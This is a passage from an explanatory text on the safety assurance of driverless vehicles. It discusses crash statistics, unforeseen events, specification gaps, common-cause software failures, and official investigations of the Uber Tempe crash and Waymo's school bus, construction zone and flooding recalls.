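The average driver, however, is a lower standard than the competent driver in the UN rules. In simulations, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road. It cannot compare its crash rate with that of real drivers like this because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

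Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers. A rough calculation supports that decision. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo's three or so crashes with serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, except where it had not yet obtained the police report. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on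 how accurately the simulation represents the sensors and the people involved.

The number of miles driven will soon no longer be an obstacle by itself. The fleet drove about 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would pass 435 million in the spring of 2027, which would be enough even if one death had occurred.

But the vehicle changes as the miles accumulate. Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper on ultrahigh dependability, points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Suppose a new release has driven 20 million miles without a death. From those miles alone, the formula gives an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost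 14 times the human rate. Ignoring all earlier miles would be too strict, since a new release usually shares most of its code and training with the one before. How much the earlier miles should count depends on what changed between releases, which can't be determined from the mileage total.

Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had no crashes with serious injury or worse in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the human rate would have had none about 15% of the time. The figures for crashes with any injury are more informative because these crashes are more common. Waymo had about 7 in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 56.

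None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Analysts have also pointed out that the fleet drives only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The record offers some reassurance for a town with icy winters, but the town would need a separate argument about driving on ice. Before each release, Waymo argues in a safety case that its vehicles are safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked, not as proof that the vehicles are safe enough.

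### Rare events and events nobody listed

Crash statistics summarize past events, but a safety argument must also cover events that have not happened yet. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for surroundings that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Such surroundings, including public streets, contain edge cases, which are unusual situations that nobody foresaw and, in some cases, nobody could have foreseen.

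Rare events can be a problem together even when each one hardly matters. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd event, and each happened once in 100 million miles, a vehicle would meet one every 10,000 miles on average. An engineer who considered them one by one might find that none justified a week's effort, and removing the hundred most worrying kinds would leave the combined rate almost unchanged. Testing would also reveal them slowly, because after ten million miles a fleet would have met fewer than a tenth of the kinds.

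There is a simple way to estimate how much of this variety a set of observations has missed. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the shuttle's engineers record 10,000 encounters on the route and sort them into types, such as a dog on a lead or a cyclist riding against the traffic. They find 30 types that occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a type they have never recorded is the number of types seen once divided by the number of encounters:

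30/10,000 = 0.003, or about 0.3%.

An encounter in the record would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 if none of those was of the same type. This is true of 30 of the 10,000 encounters, or 0.3%, so about the same share of the next encounters should be new. If the shuttle has 200 encounters a day, the engineers should at first expect a new type of encounter about every other day.

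The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mixture as past ones. If the engineers made their recordings in spring and the carnival takes place in August, the 0.3% doesn't cover the procession. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into types. With only three types, "person", "vehicle" and "animal", none would occur just once and the estimate would be zero, although the engineers would know no more about the route. It also gives every new type the same weight, whether it is a man carrying a mattress or a child lying in the road. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If types seen only once keep turning up, the engineers have more to learn about the route, but a low estimate doesn't show that they have learned enough.

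Gansch and Adee's ontological uncertainty goes beyond this, because it includes things for which the engineers have no category. Rueß and Burton add that the surroundings can change and produce conditions the designers never considered. A town might legalise electric scooters a year after the shuttle enters service, which would make a previously complete list of road users incomplete.

A sensible reply is that a vehicle can respond safely to something its makers never thought of. If the shuttle stops for any solid object in its path, its makers don't have to list mattresses or stilt-walkers. The 0.3% is the chance of meeting something new, and the chance of hitting it should be much lower. Waymo makes a similar point about its fleet, which now drives millions of miles a week, enough to regularly encounter people stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights. The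 company argues that if its vehicles could not handle many of these situations, their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers.

This reply deals with much of the worry about ordinary variety. But a general rule such as "stop for anything solid" works only if the sensors register the object and stopping is the right response, which it isn't in front of the hospital's ambulance entrance. The fleet's record shows that its vehicles have coped well, on average, with the new situations met so far, but it gives less reassurance about future changes in their surroundings.

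Engineers can also make the surroundings less open, and a narrow operational design domain reduces ignorance most when somebody can enforce its boundaries. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) acknowledges that people already describe some railway and factory systems as fully autonomous, but explains that these operate in relatively controlled environments. A fence around a factory robot keeps out children, dogs and processions without anyone having to list them. The shuttle's domain is narrow too, but it is only a description, and anyone can still walk across the market square. The makers can take the vehicle out of service at night or when snow is forecast, but they cannot control who will be in the square at noon.

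### The gap between what people want and what they specify

Even if engineers could list everything that might happen on the route, they would still have to decide what the shuttle should do in each case. Burton and McDermid call the difference between "intended and specified functionality" the semantic gap. It exists because people's intentions are partly unspoken and ambiguous, and cover more than any explicit specification. A bus driver told to "give way to pedestrians" fills in the rest from experience, but a program has only the rules its makers write and what it learns from the examples they choose.

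On market day, shoppers stand all over the shuttle's path. If it stops whenever anyone is within two metres, it will never cross the square, but if it stops only for people within half a metre, it will pass too close to toddlers. A human driver creeps forward, makes eye contact, and leaves more room for a child than for a stallholder who has stepped back to let the bus through. The makers can add rules for children, eye contact and stallholders, but each new rule needs definitions, and those definitions have borderline cases of their own.

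Burton and McDermid attribute the gap in knowledge to three causes: the complexity of the system's surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people who understand the context to a machine that does not. They classify the resulting uncertainty by where it affects safety.

Specification uncertainty concerns what counts as acceptably safe behaviour. It includes whether the engineers have described the surroundings completely enough to judge their test data. In the square, it is the doubt about how close is too close. Technical uncertainty concerns how the components will perform. The shuttle may react unpredictably to something new, or differently to two scenes that look alike. Rueß and Burton cite lens flare, which distorts a camera image, and manhole covers, which can cause false radar reflections. Assurance uncertainty, a term the regulatory literature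 has borrowed, concerns whether the argument for safety is complete and valid, and whether it will stay valid as the system, its surroundings and public expectations change.

These uncertainties affect one another. If nobody knows what a safe passing distance is, a thousand tests that show the shuttle always leaves one metre do not establish that it passes people safely. The assurance case is weak because of the specification, even though the measurements are good. Burton and McDermid find a similar problem in ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a component fault. It requires developers to argue that few unknown triggering conditions remain, but offers no guidance on setting a numerical limit.

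More information can reduce technical uncertainty, but some specification uncertainty needs a decision. Burton and McDermid include competing objectives and differing definitions of tolerable risk in this second kind. For example, passengers want to reach the hospital on time, while shoppers want the shuttle to keep its distance. Engineers can measure how often a one-metre gap leads to a collision, but someone with authority must decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. Until then, the engineers have no fixed claim to gather evidence for.

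Regulators can avoid part of the problem by specifying results and leaving the behaviour open. The European regulation and the UN rules do this when they compare driverless vehicles with human drivers. Nobody has to define the perfect way to cross a market square if the shuttle injures fewer people there than a good bus driver would. Such a standard can also reveal mistakes in the detailed specification, since a shuttle that follows a bad rule perfectly will still have a poor safety record.

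Results arrive only after the vehicle is in service, but the engineers have to choose a passing distance before then. An average can also hide a transfer of risk between groups. A vehicle could injure far fewer passengers and slightly more pedestrians, and still look better overall. Waymo's figures allow a partial check because they list groups outside the vehicle separately. Crashes with injuries fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so the improvement didn't put any of these groups at greater risk. Waymo's published comparison doesn't separate out children or wheelchair users. If the town cares about them in particular, it has to say so in advance, so it still has to do some of the work of specification.

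### When a test relies on a mistaken theory

Engineers who have settled on a specification still have to test the system against it. A test can never reproduce every detail of real use, so they need a theory about which details matter. When they drive the shuttle towards a child-sized dummy, they assume that the dummy resembles a child in every way that affects the sensors. They may have good reasons for this assumption, but if the radar responds to something about a living body that the dummy lacks, the test will give the same misleading result however often they repeat it. Philosophers of science call observations that depend on such assumptions theory-laden.

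In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) applies this idea to accidents. He argues that some systems fail because engineers believed something false that they had good reason to believe at the time, and he calls such a failure an epistemic accident. These accidents do not fit the usual assumption that a technical failure means somebody made an error that better work would have prevented.

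The main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof while flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. The sudden loss of pressure killed a flight attendant, but the pilots landed the aircraft with everyone else alive. Engineers had long known that metal fatigue causes cracks, and had designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop at reinforcing straps and let the pressure escape through a small flap of skin. They assumed that the metal around a tear would be sound. But after nearly 90,000 short flights in warm, salty air, the glue in one of the aircraft's joints had failed and many small cracks had formed along the rivets. When the cracks joined up, the straps could not stop the tear.

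The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the airline's maintenance programme had failed to detect the failing glue and the fatigue damage. Better inspections might have saved the flight, so critics can reply that this was an ordinary mistake. That does not fully answer Downer, because the designers expected the fuselage to survive a crack that inspectors had missed. It didn't, because their theory of how it would tear did not fit an old aircraft with many cracks close together.

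Downer's category depends on a judgement about what was reasonable to believe beforehand, and a manufacturer whose product has killed someone has an interest in calling the accident unforeseeable. Downer's later article *737-Cabriolet* also challenges the view that technological knowledge is objectively knowable. Many engineers would reject that challenge, but they can still accept the more modest conclusion that no finite programme of tests can check all the assumptions on which it relies. Using tests that rely on different assumptions makes it less likely that one mistaken theory will affect all the results.

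Aviation's record is also a reason not to be too pessimistic. In a paper on jetliners and nuclear energy, Downer explains why the calculations that predict a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle but do work in practice. Downer holds that aviation engineers manage reliability by means highly specific to their field, so their success does not show that the same calculations can be trusted elsewhere. Rushby describes some of the conditions that help keep airliners safe. Airlines promptly report every incident, investigators examine it dispassionately, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after problems with its batteries. A maker of driverless shuttles would need comparable reporting, investigation and regulation before it could claim similar confidence in their reliability.

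### What a proof leaves untested

Mathematical proof avoids some of the limits of testing because it can cover every input, not just the sample that testers have time to try. In the earlier example of software that must always return a value, a correct proof that the program contains no infinite loop would close that deficit completely, with no need to estimate how likely a loop was or count the hours the program had run without one.

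Rushby helps to locate what remains by dividing assurance into four claims, which amount to the following:

1. What the requirements ask for is what the customer actually wants.
2. The engineers' assumptions about the world are accurate.
3. As long as those assumptions hold, any system that meets the specification will also meet the requirements.
4. On the same condition, the finished system does what the specification lays down.

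For software, claims 3 and 4 concern relationships between documents, including the program itself. If engineers write these documents in a precise mathematical language, a computer can check those relationships. Claim 1 relates a document to what people want, and claim 2 relates one to the physical world. A proof can use an assumption about the world but cannot establish that the assumption is true. Rushby adds that even for claims 3 and 4, the engineers must explain why they trust the checking tool and why the formal documents mean what people take them to mean.

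In their example of automatic emergency braking, Rueß and Burton define a set *S* of known safe states. The proof has to show that braking from any state in *S* leaves the car in *S*. This is a strong result if the states in *S* are in fact safe and the car's sensors correctly identify its state.

A calculation for the shuttle shows how much can depend on one assumption. At 25 km/h it travels 6.94 metres per second. Suppose the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond and then slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes respond plus the distance covered while braking:

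6.94 × 0.25 + 6.94²/(2 × 6) ≈ 5.8 metres.

The engineers could prove that the program brakes at once whenever it receives a report of a stationary obstacle at least six metres ahead, and that the shuttle then stops in time. But if wet leaves on the road halve the braking force, the stopping distance becomes about 9.8 metres, and the shuttle hits an obstacle six metres away. The proof is still correct, because it applied only to a road with enough grip.

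Besides grip, the proof assumes that the sensors report every obstacle and measure its distance correctly, that the computer runs the program as written, and that the obstacle stays still. It also equates safety with stopping within six metres, although braking that hard might throw a standing passenger to the floor. The engineers can test several of these assumptions and restrict the domain to make others more likely to hold. For example, they can keep the shuttle in the depot until someone has swept the route, but they will do so only if somebody has noticed that the proof depends on clean roads.

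## How does a gap in knowledge become a failure that repeats?

A gap in knowledge causes harm only when several things go wrong together. Wet leaves could lie on the shuttle's route for weeks without hurting anyone, because pedestrians seldom step out just six metres in front of it. But if such a combination causes harm once, it can do so again with any vehicle of the same design.

### From an assumption to an accident

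Suppose the shuttle has to work in heavy rain. Raindrops reflect some of the lidar's light, so without a filter the shuttle would brake for rain. The engineers write a filter that deletes small, faint clusters of lidar points, assuming that a person always produces a bigger cluster than raindrops do. They have confirmed this in drizzle but have not checked it in a downpour, which can weaken the signal from someone in a wet, dark coat until it looks much like rain.

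The test team then simulates rain with a model from the same engineers. In this model, people produce large clusters in any weather, so the simulated shuttle stops for all of them. More simulations would not reveal the mistake, because the tests share the design's assumption.

A few months after the launch, a woman in a dark coat is in the middle of the market square when a cloudburst starts. The filter removes her from the sensor data along with the rain, and the shuttle does not brake. Any other shuttle in the fleet would have done the same, because they all run the same filter. This is a systematic failure, and it can recur in every cloudburst until somebody changes the software.

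Many untested assumptions never lead to an accident, because they are true, because the condition that would expose them never occurs, or because another safeguard works. The makers could have kept the shuttle in the depot during downpours, or fitted a radar that triggers the brakes without using the lidar filter. A few hours on a real road in real rain might also have exposed the problem.

A systematic failure can look random to people who don't know its cause. In the next cloudburst, the shuttle may stop for thirty people with large umbrellas and fail to stop for someone without one. An operator who sees one failure among thousands of successful stops may blame a dirty sensor, clean it, and send the shuttle out again with the same filter.

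### Why a backup may fail too

Engineers often protect against worn-out parts by fitting a spare. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this greatly improves reliability because physical parts wear out independently, but that the same may not hold for software. If the shuttle has a second computer with the same filter, both computers will delete the woman in the dark coat, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Their outputs will match, so a device that compares them will not detect the error.

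An obvious improvement is to have separate teams write the two programs. This is called N-version programming, where N is the number of programs, and a voting device usually acts on the majority's answer. By the 1980s, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and two controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement turned the signals red. The calculations in favour of N-version programming assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

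Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of that assumption in 1986. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

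The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, because their test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed. That statistic implies that independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

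One pair of programs shows how strong the connection could be. A program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If they had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been

323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3.

The Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. Using it as a backup would have prevented none of those failures, even though the two programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

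Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, so people may make the same mistakes because the same parts of a problem are difficult.

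A second program would still have been well worth having. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. The theory predicted about 0.4, so it overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than 30. Some shared failures might also have been less dangerous than they appear, because the researchers recorded a failure if any of 241 results was wrong. Two programs could fail on the same case with different wrong answers, and a system like Gothenburg's, which goes to a safe state when its programs disagree, could catch that.

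Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Even if the central finding doesn't apply everywhere, it is a clear counterexample, so engineers can no longer take independence for granted in a safety case. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

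The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification. Twenty versions from one model may be less diverse than two from different teams, so the number of versions is a poor measure of the protection they provide.

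### What an average can hide

A shared weakness also affects how to interpret a fleet's expected number of accidents. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 500 shuttles, each running for 400 hours a year in heavy rain. The engineers think there is a 10% chance that heavy rain causes failures in the shuttles' pedestrian detection. If it does, the fleet will average one harmful event per 10,000 shuttle-hours in heavy rain. If it doesn't, rain will cause none.

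The fleet spends 500 × 400 = 200,000 hours a year in heavy rain. If the weakness exists, the engineers should expect 200,000/10,000 = 20 harmful events a year. The overall expected number is

0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0 = 2.

The average is about two events a year, but a year with two events is very unlikely. There is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 20.

Now suppose that the weakness comes from a part that varies in manufacture, so that each shuttle has its own independent 10% chance of having it. About 50 shuttles would be affected, and the expected number of events would again be two. The likely outcomes are completely different:

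| | All shuttles share the weakness or none has it | Each shuttle has its own 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful events in a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of a year with none | about 90% | about 14% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 10% | less than 0.01% |

Buying more shuttles makes only the right-hand fleet more predictable, because differences between its vehicles average out. With 5,000 shuttles, the left-hand fleet would still have a 90% chance of no events, but a 10% chance of about 200.

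The 10% expresses epistemic uncertainty, unlike the rate of one event per 10,000 hours. Either the detector has this weakness in heavy rain or it doesn't, and investigation could move the estimate towards 0% or 100%. If the weakness exists, a short trial with 1,000 hours of heavy rain would have only about a 10% chance of producing a harmful event, so a trial without one would leave the engineers almost as uncertain as before. They would learn more by checking directly whether the detector misses people in the rain, because most misses don't end in a collision.

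### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, examined the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

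| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down again. |
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, too late for the braking it was designed to use. |
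| About 1 second | The operator looked up. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer. |
| Impact | The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the vehicle was roughly 100 metres away, but the NTSB found that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive's report on the investigation, the system had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot* reports that it also discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it failed to recognize that she was moving into the vehicle's path.

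Uber's design made the late recognition more dangerous. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

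The missing provision is a clear example of a systematic cause, although one crash cannot show how often it would have led to a failure.

The crash also involved a *systemic* failure, a term that is easy to confuse with *systematic*. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, while a systemic failure arises from the way a whole organisation, or a group of organisations, works. A wrong number in a braking program can cause systematic failures even at an excellent company. A company that never reviews its operators' work has a systemic problem, which may show up differently each time.

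The NTSB's findings describe such a problem. The board found that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one less than five months before the crash, and Fortune reports that the unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

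Correcting the software would have addressed one systematic cause but left these conditions in place, so the NTSB directed some of its recommendations to governments. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies that test driverless systems and to evaluate those assessments. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that, according to a 2021 list, the board later rated NHTSA's responses to both recommendations unacceptable.

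These findings are official, but treating them as evidence of assurance deficits is an interpretation, and it fits some parts of the case better than others. The claim that the vehicle was safe to test depended on the vehicle handling pedestrians well enough for the route and on the operator dealing with whatever the system could not. The NTSB described the system's limitations as an *anticipated* risk that Uber did not manage adequately. Uber therefore knew in general that its system would make mistakes, so ignorance does not excuse its failure to prepare for them.

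The assumption that the operator would watch the road is a better example. Uber filmed its operators and could have checked whether they did, but the NTSB found that it rarely reviewed the recordings. Any earlier recordings of distracted operators would have been counter-evidence that the company had but had not looked at.

The assumption about pedestrians would have been harder to check from records alone. Ten years of crash records listed no injured pedestrians on that stretch of road, so an engineer who consulted only those records might have concluded that pedestrians were not a concern there. An hour spent watching the road might have suggested the opposite. The city later counted 66 people on foot near the crash site in one day, although a musical event nearby had probably raised the number. The stretch had no pavement, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a path.

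### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much better overall crash record than the average human driver, but they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In the United States, traffic must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, because children may be about to cross. The official documents don't report any injuries to children in these incidents.

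On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on 22 September, a Waymo vehicle with nobody at the wheel stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus, near children getting off. The agency knew of one incident, but with Waymo's fleet driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents to be high.

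According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, the company's software had features to stop its vehicles from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After this change, a vehicle waiting for a school bus could calculate that it might be in the bus's way. It would then drive on to make room while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

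The features were older, and Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The fault therefore arose from the combination of an old part and a new one, and an engineer who examined either alone could have found it sensible. NHTSA notes that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, before the release, so the fault could not have appeared during those miles. Koopman notes that new failures of this kind weaken safety claims that rely on past mileage.

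Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring, also on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. In October its engineers noticed that these events were becoming more frequent, found the cause and wrote a fix. The company installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its usual release schedule. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the behaviour.

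School officials in Austin, Texas, doubted that the problem was over. By 20 November they had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, and they asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times in Texas* reports that, according to the officials, five of these happened in November, after Waymo said it had changed its software. Some of the five may have involved vehicles that did not yet have the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reports a further incident on 1 December, which the installation period cannot explain.

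On 24 November, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving as the schools had requested and whether it planned a recall. Waymo chose a recall but kept driving. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

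### Incidents after the remedy

A remote assistant's error was an additional cause of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts. An empty Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a question to the assistant, a person who can advise the vehicle from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle then drove past the bus.

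The software had stopped correctly and sent the assistant a relevant question. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo vehicle. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer, and its preliminary report left the probable cause open. Only changing the software to keep waiting for school buses might not have prevented this incident if a person could still tell the vehicle that the signals were off.

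On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. It found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The NTSB's separate investigation was still under way.

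The vehicles went on passing stopped school buses after Waymo believed it had solved the problem, but we cannot tell from the count alone whether the correction failed. The affected software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the agency's investigation then stayed open for almost another year. Even if the rate of incidents had fallen by half, most of them could have come in the longer period. Publicity may also have led more people to report them. And if different faults caused the later incidents, the correction may have removed the original one completely.

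Waymo's reply has similar limits. A lack of citations is good news, but weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because the first event Waymo found did not lead to a citation. Koopman explains that the reports came mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta people had to witness the violations. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road.

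A rate would be more informative than either count. Education Week (2026) quotes a Waymo statement that its vehicles safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, one mistake per thousand would still mean about two illegal passes a week. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record on this offence may be ten times worse than human drivers', while Waymo says its vehicles were better than humans from the beginning. Neither has published enough to settle the disagreement. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed for a proper comparison.

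NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The investigation concerns whether the vehicle was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The crash did not involve a stopped school bus, and there is no evidence that it had the same cause.

### Other recalls

The school bus recall was one of several. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because it could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions over about two years, none with injuries. The company had finished correcting the problem across its fleet in December 2024, before the recall.

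Construction zones produced a clearer example of many copies of the same software failing in the same way. On 19 April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones five times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it changed how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven of its vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and returned to freeways on 25 June with new software.

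Seven vehicles running the same software can easily make the same mistake when they encounter the same traffic cones, whereas seven worn-out relays would be very unlikely to fail on the same day in the same area. A human driver who enters a closed lane also makes a mistake, but the next driver judges the situation independently.

In May 2026, Waymo also recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but fail to stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. In the incident that led to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty vehicle's sensors detected water that it might not be able to cross, but its response was inadequate because it drove on at reduced speed.

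### The gaps behind the incidents

Waymo's recall filings describe defects and remedies. They do not discuss assurance deficits or describe the tests that preceded each release, so any account of what the engineers did not know is an inference.

For the August 2025 release, Waymo needed evidence that a new way of predicting other road users would not make its vehicles less safe around school buses. The incidents showed that it did make them less safe. Waymo's testers may have left out encounters with stopped buses, or they may have included them but never with a waiting vehicle that appears to block the bus. In the second case, the tests would have shared an assumption with the design, as in the rain example. The public documents don't show whether either happened.

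Events after the remedy suggest another gap. Engineers could have excellent evidence that the correction stops vehicles from driving on to clear the way for a school bus, but still lack good evidence that the vehicles stay stopped for school buses. A child crossing the road depends on the second, much broader claim, since the first addresses only one cause of failure. The incident on 12 January is consistent with this gap, because a human answer was enough to set the vehicle moving again.

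The safety of that step depended on remote assistants reliably recognizing a school bus's signals. NHTSA had already asked about the assistants' role in its letter of 3 December, almost six weeks before the incident. It is not publicly known whether Waymo had tested their reliability at this task by then.

The remedies in the school bus and construction zone recalls also both changed which of two competing rules takes priority. Before the school bus remedy, the software gave priority to getting out of a bus's way over staying still. Before the construction zone remedy, it may have given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of a closed lane. Each of these rules is reasonable, and the software might pass a test of either one alone. The filings are too brief to show that the two problems are related.

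## What gaps do learned components and general-purpose AI agents add?

An engineer wrote the shuttle's rain filter as a rule that a colleague could have read and questioned. A modern driving system instead learns from examples how to recognise a person, and reading its program reveals little about what it has learned. General-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks described in ordinary language, add further gaps because their makers don't know in advance what the tasks will be or where the agents will carry them out.

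### Examples in place of a written rule

A programmer would struggle to define a pedestrian in terms of coloured dots in a camera image, because some pedestrians wear long coats, carry umbrellas or sit on kerbs. Engineers use machine learning instead. They collect thousands of images, and people label them by drawing a box around each pedestrian. A training program runs the images through a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The program compares the output with the labels and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. After many repetitions the network reproduces most of the labels, and the engineers hope that it will generalise, meaning that it will also be right about new images.

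In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) describes training as producing a function *f* that should match a true function *g*, which gives the right answer for every possible image. Nobody can write *g* down, and the engineers know its value only for images that someone has labelled. The labelled images therefore partly serve as a specification, but each label covers only one image, whereas a written rule such as "Stop for any person within six metres" covers every person.

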